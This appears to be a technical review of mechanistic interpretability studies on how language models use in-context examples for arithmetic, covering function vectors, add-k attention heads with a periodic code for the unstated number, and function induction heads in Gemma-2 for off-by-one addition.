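| Pythia-12B, numerals | 48.6 | 64.3 | 64.3 | all |
| Pythia-12B, words | 25.7 | 44.3 | 50.0 | about 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, numerals | 30.0 | 55.0 | 76.7 | about 54% |

For Pythia-12B, a single vector does nearly as well as an actual example. The vector contains no information about particular operands, so the model must already have been able to do most of these calculations. Because the vector acts only at the answer position, this gain doesn't require changes at the earlier tokens of the query.

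The figures are somewhat optimistic because Polyakov and colleagues added each vector at various layers and reported the best result, apparently choosing the layer on the same problems they scored. The test sets were also small, with 120 problems for Llama and fewer for each of Pythia's notations, so a few lucky answers would change the results noticeably. The vector may also have corrected different problems than the example did.

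They argue that the vector mainly encodes the output format, since it averages over additions, subtractions and multiplications and so probably can't encode a particular operation. This rules out a signal such as "add", but the average could still contain anything common to all the examples. For instance, it could make the model more likely to evaluate the expression before the equals sign, or to favour numbers within the usual range.

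The layer where the vector works best may help to distinguish these possibilities. In Pythia-12B, it was most effective in the earlier layers. If it only raised the logits of numerals, it should also work when added near the end, after the calculation. The stronger effect in earlier layers suggests that later layers respond to the vector, perhaps by retrieving the operands or starting the calculation. This evidence is weak, though, because later layers might just convert the vector into a form that affects the output.

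A more direct test would be to add the vector for numerals to a query written in words. If the vector sets only the notation, the model should give the right number as a numeral. If it starts the calculation, the model might give more right answers in either notation. The paper doesn't report this test or classify the errors that the vectors corrected.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector leaves 21.7 of the 46.7 points unrecovered, even though all the problems are in numerals. One possible reason is that the vector acts only at the answer position, while the example also had effects at the query's operators. Averaging over different operations may also lose information that this model uses. The vector may also be incomplete, since it combines far fewer heads than the vectors for Pythia-12B. For Llama, the paper's claim that a common pattern can replace the example holds for only about half of the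 gain.

### The example's partial sums

An example could also help if the model computes intermediate steps while processing it, such as 1+3=4 in "1+3+4=8", and then uses this partial sum, or the procedure behind it, for the query. Polyakov and colleagues looked for partial sums in Pythia-12B with the logit lens. The partial sums 1+3 and 3+4 were most readable at the equals signs of the example and the query, where they appeared only in late layers. Even at the best positions, a given partial sum from the example was the top prediction in only about a fifth to a quarter of the problems.

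By these late layers, most of the information from the example has already moved to the answer position. They infer that the model doesn't use the example's partial sums to solve the query. This would follow if the sums didn't form before the logit lens first shows them. But the logit lens can miss a number that the model stores in another form, such as the periodic features found in GPT-J. Pythia-12B could compute the partial sum earlier in such a form, and attention heads could then read it from the equals sign.

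The edited examples provide better evidence. "alpha+house+x=8" has no partial sums to compute, yet Pythia-12B still solved 69.4% of the selected problems, so it can't need partial sums for at least those. The other 30.6% may have failed because partial sums helped, but the strange words could also have interfered with the arithmetic, or the benefit may have depended on the exact original prompt.

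### Wrong answers in examples for other tasks

Polyakov and colleagues relate their result to a well-known finding about classification, in which the model chooses a label such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in the examples with random ones. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and scored answers in two ways. With 16 examples per prompt, random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

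The fact that random labels are sometimes right by chance doesn't explain the result. When every label was wrong, GPT-J still kept 97% of the gain from examples on multiple-choice questions, though it lost nearly 10 points on classification. Min and colleagues found that other parts of the examples mattered more than correct labels. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of their tests. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Leaving out either the inputs or the labels, which breaks the format, generally gave scores about as low as using no examples.

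These changes resemble the edits to "1+3+4=8", but the wrong number seems to have done more harm in arithmetic. Pythia-12B gained about 24 points overall from an example. If a wrong result removed 62.6% of this gain, as it did on the selected problems, the loss over all problems would be about 15 points. This estimate is rough because it ignores how wrong results affect the other problems.

The 0% accuracy after an example whose result is not a number also has no counterpart in classification. Min and colleagues took the permitted label with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a model could still score well after examples with random words. Pythia-12B presumably could answer with any token in its vocabulary, and any answer in the wrong form counted as an error.

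Later work disputes how far the random-label result holds, even for classification. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) fitted a line to accuracy as a function of the percentage of correct labels. On average over 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of wrong labels, or roughly 31 points from all correct to all wrong. For GPT-J on a hate speech dataset, the gap reached 80 points. Averaging over datasets had hidden such cases, and the scoring method and choice of datasets also affected the result. Labels mattered least on tasks the models could hardly do even with correct examples.

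*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* also introduces a measure of how much of the gain from examples depends on correct labels:

$$\frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{none}}}$$

Here y is the accuracy with correct labels, random labels or no examples. Using the accuracies on Polyakov's selected problems, with wrong results in place of random labels, the formula gives (100 − 37.4)/(100 − 0), or about 0.63. By this measure, the correct result accounts for more than half of the example's benefit, although this comparison also lacks the missing control.

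Accuracy can also hide the effect of labels, because a model can become less certain of the right label and still choose it. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probability that Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon models gave to the right label. On tasks where the models did better than guessing, this probability almost always fell when the examples had random labels. In one test on film reviews, Llama-2-7B's average log likelihood dropped by 0.42, which corresponds to multiplying a typical probability by about 0.66. The effect grew with the number of examples, and the largest Llama-2 model did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the earlier study saw so little effect partly because it always used 16 examples, tested mostly smaller models and did not measure probability.

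Results also depend on which layers researchers examine. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) read predictions from intermediate layers after correct and incorrect examples. The predictions were similar in early layers but diverged at a certain layer, after which accuracy with incorrect examples kept falling. Some attention heads in late layers copied the false information, and ablating them reduced the drop in accuracy. Polyakov and colleagues' patching results for altered examples come mainly from the first layers, where we would expect little difference between correct and incorrect examples even if later layers respond differently to them.

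### When only the answers contain the rule

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate two ways in which examples can help. In task recognition, the model identifies a task it already knows from the kinds of inputs and answers in the prompt. In task learning, it works out a new relation between them. If a model relies only on recognition, its prediction doesn't depend on which answer belongs to which input:

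$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

A model can recognise the task from film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", then use what it learned in training, even if every label in the examples is wrong. Written sums are similar because the plus signs in the query already show the operation. The example answers only need to show that a numeral should follow.

To test recognition alone, Pan and colleagues used random labels with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. Accuracy was above chance even in models with 350 million parameters, but hardly improved with larger models or more examples. To test learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and changed the assignment for every prompt. Small models did poorly even with many examples, while the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 to match their accuracy with the ordinary labels.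 *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) links the two abilities to different attention heads and tests the link by ablation.

Model size has a similar effect when the labels contradict what a model already knows. According to *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), small models largely ignore flipped labels and rely on the usual meaning of the words, while large models can follow the examples. So the small effect of wrong labels in Min and colleagues' study partly reflects the size of most of their models. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) still supports their view. It attributes much of the gain from examples in classification to showing the permitted labels and their format, and reports that the models' ability to choose the right label improved less reliably.

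None of this can apply to the add-k prompts of Hu and colleagues, such as "5→8, 1→4, 2→", where only the answers reveal k. Suppose we replace the answers 8 and 4 with numbers chosen at random, independently of k. By Bayes' rule, the examples then leave the probabilities of the possible values of k unchanged:

$$P(k \mid \text{inputs}, \text{random answers}) = P(k)$$

If k could be any of ten equally likely numbers, no model could average better than one correct answer in ten. It might still output a numeral, but it could not determine which one was correct. Similarly, in the off-by-one addition that Ye and colleagues study, a model given examples with random answers could still calculate 3+3=6, but the examples would give it no basis for adding one.

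Min and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic tasks may depend more on correct labels, and that in-context learning may fail where the model hasn't already learned the relation between inputs and labels. Kossen and colleagues tested such a case by having models identify who wrote each of a set of private messages between two of the paper's authors. The models couldn't have learned the two writers' styles from their training data, so only the labels in the examples could connect a style to a name. Llama-2 models did significantly better than chance, and their accuracy rose with more examples.

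## How examples convey an unstated number to add

In the add-k task of Hu and colleagues, five examples have to convey a number that appears nowhere in the prompt. With k = 17, a prompt might be

5→22#61→78#30→47#88→105#12→29#45→

and the right answer is 62. The inputs range from 1 to 100 and k ranges from 1 to 30. Most of the experiments use Llama-3-8B-instruct, which has a single token for each number in this range and so gives its whole answer in one prediction. It solves 87% of the problems.

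Prompts for k = 17 and k = 18 can have the same inputs, arrows and query, and differ only in the example answers. Any consistent difference in the model's internal states between the two must therefore come from k.

As a baseline, a model with no information about k could be right at most 3.3% of the time, because all thirty values of k are equally common.

### Choosing heads by optimisation

Hu and colleagues built function vectors for this task but chose the heads in a new way. For each k, they created 100 random prompts with five examples each, using every number from 1 to 100 once as the query, and averaged each head's output at the final arrow. They write h_k for the average of head h.

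They then gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a coefficient c between 0 and 1 and added up the weighted averages:

$$v_k(c) = \sum_h c_h\, h_k$$

They added this vector to the residual stream at the arrow of a zero-shot prompt, a third of the way through the model's layers, and adjusted the coefficients to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{k,\,x}\big[\ell(x,\ x+k;\ v_k(c))\big] + \lambda \sum_h |c_h|$$

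Here x is the query number, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer x + k. The second term penalises every head that contributes. With λ = 0.05, using a head at full strength adds 0.05 to the loss, so the head is worth keeping only if it reduces the cross-entropy by roughly that much, for example by raising the right answer's probability from 60% to about 63%.

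The optimisation used 25 of the 30 values of k. On queries that it hadn't used, the weighted vector gave 83% accuracy for those 25 values and 87% for the other five, compared with 89% and 92% with real examples. The chosen heads therefore also work for values of k that the optimisation didn't use. The vectors for the five new values came from prompts with examples of those values, so this doesn't show that one can construct the vector for a new k without such prompts.

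33 heads had coefficients above 0.2, and the other 991 were below 0.01. Adding the averages of the 33 heads without weights gave 85% accuracy on zero-shot prompts, close to the 87% with real examples. The earlier selection method from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, which ranks heads by their individual effects, reached 31% with its top 33 heads and 5% with its top 10. The two sets of 33 share 13 heads.

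This comparison favours the optimisation because its loss rewards almost exactly what the test measures. The comparison shows that the 33 heads are a much better substitute for the examples, but it does not show that each of them matters more than the higher-ranked heads when the model processes real examples.

### Three heads that carry k

The 33 heads could supply different things, such as the value of k or the fact that a number should follow the arrow. To separate these, Hu and colleagues took some of the heads and replaced each one's average for a particular k with its average over all thirty values of k. This removes information about k from a head but keeps everything the prompts have in common. They first did this for whole layers, which are numbered from 0.

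| Layers in which the selected heads keep their information about k | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| all | 85 |
| 13 and 15 | 83 |
| 14 and 15 | 69 |
| 13 and 14 | 25 |
| 15 only | 71 |
| 13 only | 27 |
| 14 only | 3 |
| all except 13 and 15 | 5 |

The 22 selected heads outside layers 13 and 15 can lose their information about k with almost no effect on accuracy. If only those 22 heads keep it, accuracy falls nearly to the 3.3% that a model could reach without knowing k. (The paper's main text calls the drops for other combinations of layers "negligible", but its appendix, which contains these figures, calls them substantial.)

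Eleven heads remained in the two layers. Hu and colleagues preserved the information about k in only one of these heads at a time, but accuracy was generally low. They suspected that a single head's output was too weak, so they multiplied each head's output by the constant that worked best for it.

| Head (layer, number) | Multiplied by | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (15,2) | 6 | 85 |
| (15,1) | 5 | 83 |
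| (13,6) | 5 | 66 |
| best of the other eight | best value | 19 |

Without any multiplication, head (15,2) alone gave 21%, the two heads in layer 15 gave 61%, and all three gave 79%.

Either head (15,2) or head (15,1) is enough when amplified, so each must contain almost all the information about k that the model needs. The heads seem to send largely the same information, rather than one supplying the tens and another the units, and the model needs their combined strength to use it. This also suggests why ranking heads one at a time works poorly here, since even the best head has a limited effect alone.

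The unamplified result of 79% is better evidence about normal processing, because the model wouldn't ordinarily produce a head output six times its usual size. Even in this test, the information about k arrives a few layers earlier than in a normal run, because the vector enters the residual stream a third of the way through the 32 layers, while its three main heads are in layers 13 and 15.

### What the other thirty heads seem to supply

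The 79% result still included the other thirty heads, with their outputs averaged over all values of k. Hu and colleagues suspect that many of these heads set the format of the answer, for instance by making the model output a number. They also argue that the selected heads in late layers write their output too late to interact much with the query.

This is plausible, but the averages could contain more than the form. The query contains no instruction to add, and because all thirty tasks are additions, a general signal to add something would remain after averaging, as would a tendency towards answers slightly larger than the query. The function vectors that Polyakov and colleagues built for written sums are ambiguous in the same way.

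One could distinguish these possibilities by leaving the thirty heads out of the vector and sorting the model's wrong answers by type. If the model output words or punctuation, the missing heads would have supplied the form of the answer. If it output the query number unchanged, they might have supplied the instruction to add.

### Removing the three heads from real prompts

Because these tests add a vector to prompts without examples, they show only that three heads can be sufficient. To test whether the heads are necessary, Hu and colleagues ran the model on ordinary five-example prompts and replaced the three heads' outputs with their averages over all values of k. Accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. When they did the same to 20 random sets of three other heads from the 33, accuracy was at least 86% for 19 of the sets.

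The three heads are therefore unusually important, but the model must have other ways of finding k. If information about k passed only through these heads, accuracy should have fallen to about 3%, yet the model still solved nearly half as many problems as before. The paper's summary that only three heads are important for these tasks is too strong.

The optimisation may have missed some of these other routes because of its penalty. For example, a fourth head might carry the same information as head (15,2), only more weakly. Once the vector includes (15,2), adding the fourth head would improve the predictions very little, so the penalty would push its coefficient towards zero. But with (15,2) disabled in a real prompt, the fourth head may be enough for some of the problems. Other heads could also respond more strongly when the main ones fail, like the backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda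 describe.

### A six-dimensional code for k

To find out how the three heads represent k, Hu and colleagues compared each head's thirty average outputs, one for each value of k. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Each average has 128 entries, but thirty vectors can vary in at most 29 directions. For each head, six directions accounted for 97% of the variance. When the vector for k used only these six directions from each head, accuracy was 76%, compared with 79% for the full outputs.

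Most of the six coordinates rose and fell regularly as k increased. Hu and colleagues recombined them to get six new directions whose coordinates approximately follow

$$f_i(k) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{T_i} + \varphi_i\right)$$

with periods T of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50 and a fitted shift φ for each. Two directions have period 10, and together they can give a position on a circle. This resembles the periodic code that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for the written operands of ordinary sums, but here the number never appears in the prompt.

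The next table shows how such a code could distinguish 17 from some other numbers. For simplicity, it uses a plain cosine for every direction except the second one with period 10, which is a sine. The shifts in the actual model are different.

| k | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 (cosine) | Period 10 (sine) | Period 25 | Period 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.95 | −0.19 | 0.64 |
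| 16 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.64 | −0.43 |
| 17 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.95 | −0.43 | −0.54 |
| 27 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.95 | 0.88 | −0.97 |

The value −1 for period 2 means that k is odd. The value for period 5 fits numbers that leave a remainder of 2 or 3 when divided by 5, and 17 leaves 2. The two values for period 10 correspond to an angle of 252 degrees, or seven steps of 36 degrees, so k ends in 7. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 have the same values in these four columns and differ only in the last two.

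In contrast, 16 and 17 are close together in the last two columns but have opposite values for period 2. Some of the information is redundant, since a number that ends in 7 is always odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. This redundancy may help the model read the code despite noise.

The evidence for the two slowest periods is weaker. With k between 1 and 30, a wave with period 50 completes only 60% of a cycle, and one with period 25 completes little more than a full cycle. Over this range, both might be smooth curves that happen to fit a cosine. The faster waves complete at least three cycles, so a chance match is less likely. Tests with k up to 100 would show whether the slow directions repeat.

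Transformers can learn add-k without a periodic code. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer only on this task, using up to 16 values of k spaced three apart. The average attention outputs for these values lay almost exactly on a straight line, ordered by k, with more than 99.9% of their variance along one direction. Moving along this line between the smallest and largest k made the model add intermediate values.

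That model never had to distinguish neighbouring values such as 16 and 17, so a simple line may be enough. Its training also involved no other use of numbers. Llama learned to represent numbers from ordinary text, so its heads may encode an inferred k in the periodic form it already uses for written numbers.

### Testing the parts of the code

A wave can fit a head's output well even if the model does not use it, so Hu and colleagues tested whether different directions control different parts of the answer. They call the four directions with periods 2, 5 and 10 the unit subspace, because these should encode the last digit of k. The directions with periods 25 and 50 form the magnitude subspace, which should encode the approximate size of k.

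Keeping only the part of head (15,2)'s output that lies in the unit subspace usually gave the right last digit, even though the whole answer was often wrong. For 45 + 17, this would mean answers such as 52 or 72 instead of 62. Removing the unit subspace and keeping the rest often made the last digit wrong, and these errors accounted for almost all the wrong answers. So the unit subspace carries the last digit, and the remaining directions can't replace it.

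They report similar tests for the magnitude subspace and for the other two heads, with slightly weaker evidence for head (13,6). The magnitude subspace probably encodes approximate size more than a separate tens digit, because a slow wave changes gradually from 19 to 20 instead of jumping.

Removing the direction with period 2, however, hardly increased the errors, even for whether the answer was odd or even. Redundancy is a better explanation for this than ease of guessing, because the directions with period 10 already encode whether k is odd. Hu and colleagues suggest that parity may be easy to get right, since guessing would succeed half the time, but a model reduced to guessing would also get parity wrong in about half of the cases, a large increase.

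These tests also change vectors that Hu and colleagues add to prompts without examples. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that changing part of an internal state can steer a model even if the model doesn't normally use that part for the task. This concern is less serious for add-k because the subspace comes from heads that the model uses with real examples, as the drop to 43% shows. Still, a stronger test would remove only the unit subspace from the three heads during ordinary five-example prompts. If the account is right, the model should then make more errors in the last digit, but the approximate size of its answers should change much less.

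### From k to the answer

After inferring that k is 17, the model still has to add it to 45 to answer "45→". Hu and colleagues don't trace this step. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar step in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "What is six months after August?". These questions include the number to add, so the results don't confirm that the same heads infer k from examples, but they suggest what may happen once k has reached the answer position.

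For each kind of question, Feucht and colleagues trained a procedure to find a small part of the last token's residual stream that contained the number to add. They then swapped this part between questions. For instance, moving the six from "six months after August" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to October. The swaps began to work at layer 15. After the MLP in layer 18, where the result of the addition appeared, they no longer worked well.

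Layer 15 also contains two of the three add-k heads, and it is one of the two layers in which Llama-3-8B fetches the operands of a written sum. The model may therefore use an inferred k in place of a written operand and add it in the usual way. However, these findings come from closely related but different models, and a shared layer doesn't prove that the same components are involved.

In layer 18, Feucht and colleagues found 28 MLP neurons that do much of the addition. Disabling them lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. The neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, several of which match the periods in the code for k. The same neurons contribute to questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "six months after August", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 into February.

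Disabling the 28 neurons on add-k prompts would connect the two studies fairly directly. If this mechanism also adds an inferred k, the model should do worse on those prompts, but layer 15 should still encode k.

Two of the neurons respond to parity. Disabling only these two shifted some probability from the right answer to its neighbours with the wrong parity. This is compatible with the small effect of removing the parity direction from the code for k, because the neurons could still receive parity information from the directions with period 10, and a small shift in probability doesn't have to change the model's top answer.

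Feucht and colleagues had to make the periodic features ten times as strong as normal to steer the model's answers through them alone. They take this as a sign that the features may not fully control the later calculation. Results from amplified heads in the add-k experiments warrant similar caution, since a strong artificial signal can have effects that the model's own weaker signal doesn't.

### The same test in other models

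Hu and colleagues repeated the search in three other models. They narrowed the selection to three heads in each model, all in layer 14 for the two Llama-3.2 models and all in layer 21 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and only the second column comes from prompts with real examples.

| Model | Five examples | All selected heads | Three heads | Best single head, amplified |
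| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 87 | 85 | 79 | 85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-instruct | 50 | 62 | 60 | 78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 75 | 70 | 95 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91 | 34 | 29 | 29 |

The two smaller Llama models use a very similar code. Six directions again account for 97% of the variance in each head, and the coordinates fit the same six periods. The two models share the same three heads, as expected, since one is a further-trained version of the other.

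Both models did better with the vector than with real examples. A single head's average, multiplied by five, raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy to 95%, compared with 64% when it read five examples. So this model can add almost any of the thirty numbers when the signal is clear enough. Many of its mistakes with real examples must therefore come from something other than the addition, most likely from extracting k inaccurately or too weakly from a single prompt. Each vector averages over 100 prompts with five examples each, so errors from individual prompts can cancel out, and the multiplication strengthens the remaining signal.

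Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, is the most accurate of the four models with real examples, but the three heads recover less than a third of that accuracy. Selecting more heads hardly helps, as the best selection, with 210 heads, reaches only 34%. When Hu and colleagues weighted all the heads by their fitted coefficients, accuracy rose to 61%. Much of the information may therefore be spread in small amounts over many heads.

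Qwen's code also looks different. Each of its three heads needs about eight directions to reach the same share of the variance. Only head (21,0) follows the periodic pattern well. The other two behave differently across the ranges k = 1 to 10, 11 to 20 and 21 to 30. Hu and colleagues conjecture that this comes from tokenization, because Qwen, unlike these Llama models, splits numbers into single digits.

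The breaks near each new ten fit this conjecture, but it explains the shape of the code better than it explains the low accuracy. Tokenization could also affect accuracy through the way the vector is tested. To answer 62, Qwen must predict "6" at the arrow and then "2" at the next position. It can use real examples for both predictions, but the vector is added only at the arrow and can influence the second digit only indirectly.

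Qwen can represent information about other tasks in a small share of its residual stream's dimensions. Tang and colleagues tested prompts whose examples share a factual relation. In Llama-3-8B, transferring 68 to 73 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions from a run with consistent examples into one with corrupted examples restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while transferring the remaining dimensions restored none. They report the same general pattern for Qwen2.5-7B. This makes it less likely that Qwen's weak add-k result reflects a general difference in how it learns from examples. But the residual stream can include information from many heads and MLPs, so their result doesn't show that a few heads would be enough in Qwen.

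Qwen and Llama also differ in their training data and other parts of their design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of tokenization. An early Llama model that splits numbers into digits would be a better comparison, provided it can solve add-k. If its heads showed the same breaks at 10 and 20, tokenization would be a much more convincing explanation.

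## How examples change a familiar rule

Unlike add-k examples, off-by-one examples such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5" contradict ordinary addition, which the model has already learned. To answer "3+3=" with 7, the model could calculate differently from the start, or it could calculate 6 as usual and then add one. Experiments by Ye and colleagues favour the two-step explanation, at least for Gemma-2 (9B).

### How often models follow the examples

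Ye and colleagues tested six models on 100 problems with numbers from 0 to 999 and up to 32 examples. The models were Llama-2, Mistral-v0.1 and Qwen-2.5 (7 billion parameters each), Llama-3 (8 billion), Gemma-2 (9 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion). Accuracy rose with the number of examples in every model, and Llama-3 and Phi-4 were almost always right after eight. Sometimes one example is enough, as in Ye and colleagues' conference slides, where Llama-3 completes "1+1=3, 2+2=" with 5. On problems with single-digit numbers, Llama-2, the oldest of the six, solved only 6%, while Gemma-2 solved 33% with four examples and 86% with sixteen.

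In these tests, no example had the same answer as the query. If a prompt contained "2+4=7" before "3+3=", the model could find the example with the same ordinary sum and copy its 7. Mistral and Gemma-2 were more accurate when the right answer appeared among the examples. Ye and colleagues take this as a hint that these two models rely more on copying than on the inferred rule when both are possible, but say a firm conclusion would need more careful analysis.

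They also varied the number to add, from −10 to 10, in Gemma-2 and Llama-3. Both models generally did worse as its size increased. Gemma-2 was surprisingly good at adding or subtracting 10, which may be because it reads and writes numbers digit by digit. Adding 10 to 45 changes only the 4, so for this model it resembles adding one to a single digit. Gemma-2 also did better at adding or subtracting even numbers than odd ones, which remains unexplained.

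### From the example answers to the final "="

Ye and colleagues used path patching to find the attention heads responsible, comparing off-by-one prompts with prompts whose examples were ordinary sums. With sixteen examples, F (for 3+3, the logit of 6 minus that of 7) averaged 7.17 after ordinary sums and −1.26 after off-by-one sums. The off-by-one examples therefore lowered F by 8.43 logits. This was only just enough to change the answer, since an F of −1.26 makes 7 about 3.5 times as probable as 6.

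The relative logit difference r measures how much of this shift a patch removes. With these averages, a patch that raised F from −1.26 to 1.00 would have an r of 2.26/(−8.43), or about −27%. The model would then favour 6 again, even though nearly three quarters of the examples' effect remained. The most influential head in the search, head 7 in layer 39, also had an r of −27%, but the search used prompts with only four examples, so its logits differed from those in this calculation.

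Gemma-2 has 42 layers, numbered from 0, with 16 heads each. The search worked backwards from the output.

1. Patching each head's direct effect on the output singled out ten heads with an r of more than 2% in either direction. At the final "=", six of them attend to the answers of the examples. The other four are in the last two layers and attend mainly to the "=" itself and the start-of-text marker.
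2. The next patches traced what the six heads copy from the example answers. They led to eight further heads, which act at each example's answer and attend to the "=" just before it.
3. More patching found no other heads with a large effect.

From these results, Ye and colleagues propose the following sequence.

| Position | Components | Layers | Proposed role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "=" in "1+1=3" | not traced | early | calculate the ordinary sum, 2 |
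| 3 in "1+1=3" | eight "previous token" heads | 29 to 38 | register that 3 is not the expected answer |
| final "=" | not traced | early | calculate the ordinary sum, 6 |
| final "=" | six "function induction" heads | 25 to 39 | read the mismatch from the example answers and write "add one" |
| final "=" | four "consolidation" heads | 40 and 41 | weigh 6 against 7 |

Logit lens results support the idea that the model first computes the ordinary sum and later layers change it. The logits for 6 and 7 develop similarly after ordinary and off-by-one examples until about layer 25, where the two cases begin to diverge. In the off-by-one prompts, F falls sharply after layer 38, when the strongest function induction heads, heads 7 and 12 in layer 39, write their output.

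The experiments don't show how the previous token heads detect the mismatch. In the first example, the text up to "1+1=" is the same in both kinds of prompt, so the internal state at that "=" is the same too. A head that copies information from there can produce a different output at 3 than at 2 only if it attends to the "=" more or less strongly, or also reads from the answer token.

The proposed route is also incomplete. One function induction head, head 13 in layer 25, comes before all eight previous token heads, the earliest of which is in layer 29. It must therefore get its information about the rule from components that the search didn't find.

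### Ordinary induction heads and function induction heads

The name "function induction" refers to induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022 as a mechanism for copying. Suppose a text contains "Ada Quill" and later "Ada" again, and each word is one token. At "Quill", a previous token head records that "Ada" came before. At the second "Ada", an induction head attends to "Quill" because it followed "Ada" earlier, and raises the logit of "Quill".

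At the final "=" of "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", an ordinary induction head would attend to the tokens that followed the earlier equals signs, 3 and 5, and make them more likely. It couldn't produce 7, which doesn't appear in the prompt. A function induction head attends to the same two tokens, but according to Ye and colleagues, it retrieves the difference between the expected and actual answers instead of the answers themselves.

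Halawi and colleagues found heads in late layers that copy false labels from the examples. These heads are closer to ordinary induction heads. When the examples have false labels, the model can classify a news article correctly and then replace the correct label with another from the prompt. Ye and colleagues regard this as the same two-step pattern with a simpler second step. They also warn against disabling such heads to make a model more truthful, because the heads they studied contribute to useful abilities such as decoding ciphers.

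### How the heads turn 6 into 7

Ye and colleagues tested what each function induction head contributes by adding its output while the model processed prompts such as "2=2, 3=" and recording how the digits' logits changed. They also tested three heads that had weaker effects in the search but similar attention patterns. None of the nine heads produces the whole rule. If x is the model's ordinary answer, head 7 in layer 39 promotes x+1, head 1 in layer 32 promotes all digits greater than x, head 9 in layer 24 suppresses x, and head 6 in layer 28 suppresses x−1.

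The next table applies these four effects to 3+3, where x is 6. The logits are invented.

| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary calculation | 4 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Promote x+1 | | | +3 | | |
| Suppress x | | −3 | | | |
| Suppress x−1 | −2 | | | | |
| Promote digits greater than x | | | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Result | 2 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

Each of these changes alone would leave 6 as the top answer. Together, they lower F from 5 to −2, and the model outputs 7. In the actual experiment, the combined output of the nine heads also promoted x+1 for the different input digits.

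The heads' output seems more like an instruction to add one than a finished answer. Although it comes from other prompts, it makes 4 more likely when the input is 3 and 8 more likely when the input is 7. If the added vector was the same for every input, later components must combine it with the input digit. Ye and colleagues suggest that later attention heads and MLPs help carry out the "add one". They also found important MLPs through activation patching, but leave the role of these MLPs to future work.

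The heads are also active in ordinary addition. When Ye and colleagues took the heads' output from prompts with ordinary sums, it mostly promoted x and suppressed x−1. So the unusual examples probably change what the heads output, rather than activating heads that are otherwise inactive.

The consolidation heads unexpectedly work against the function induction heads. Three of the four suppress answers other than x and one promotes them, and together they favour 6 over 7. Ye and colleagues interpret this as weighing the two candidate answers, but say they don't know exactly what these heads do or why they exist. The name "consolidation" is therefore a guess based mainly on where the heads are and what they attend to.

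### Disabling the heads

The best evidence for the function induction heads comes from ablation. In prompts with sixteen off-by-one examples, Ye and colleagues replaced the output of the six heads at the final "=" with the output the same heads produce after ordinary examples. Off-by-one accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum in all 100 problems. The result was the same when they set the six outputs to zero or replaced them with an average over ordinary sums. Replacing the output of six randomly chosen heads had hardly any effect. When they disabled the eight previous token heads instead, the model returned almost completely to ordinary addition.

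With a few late heads disabled, the model gave the ordinary sum on 100% of the problems. If the examples had changed how the model adds, disabling these heads should have led to wrong or confused answers. Instead, the model still computed the ordinary sum and output it once the heads stopped changing it. The effect was also clearer than in the add-k experiments, since the model followed the examples' rule on 0% of the problems here but still solved 43% of the add-k problems without the three main heads.

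The six heads are necessary in these prompts, but they are not the whole mechanism. To test how much of the behaviour their circuit explains, Ye and colleagues kept only its 18 heads as they were in the off-by-one run and gave all other heads their output from the ordinary run. F was then 0.56, which gives a faithfulness of

$$\frac{7.17 - 0.56}{7.17 - (-1.26)} = 78.4\%$$

The circuit alone produces most of the shift towards 7, but an F above zero means that it still favours 6 over 7 on average.

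A further search found six heads that raise the circuit's faithfulness to 89% when added, and a seventh that lowers it. With the six added, F is about −0.3, so the circuit slightly favours 7. Three of the six look like function induction heads and one looks like a consolidation head, but the other two fit none of the groups. One of those two, in layer 40, attends to its own position after ordinary examples but not after off-by-one examples, and this change may weaken the ordinary answer.

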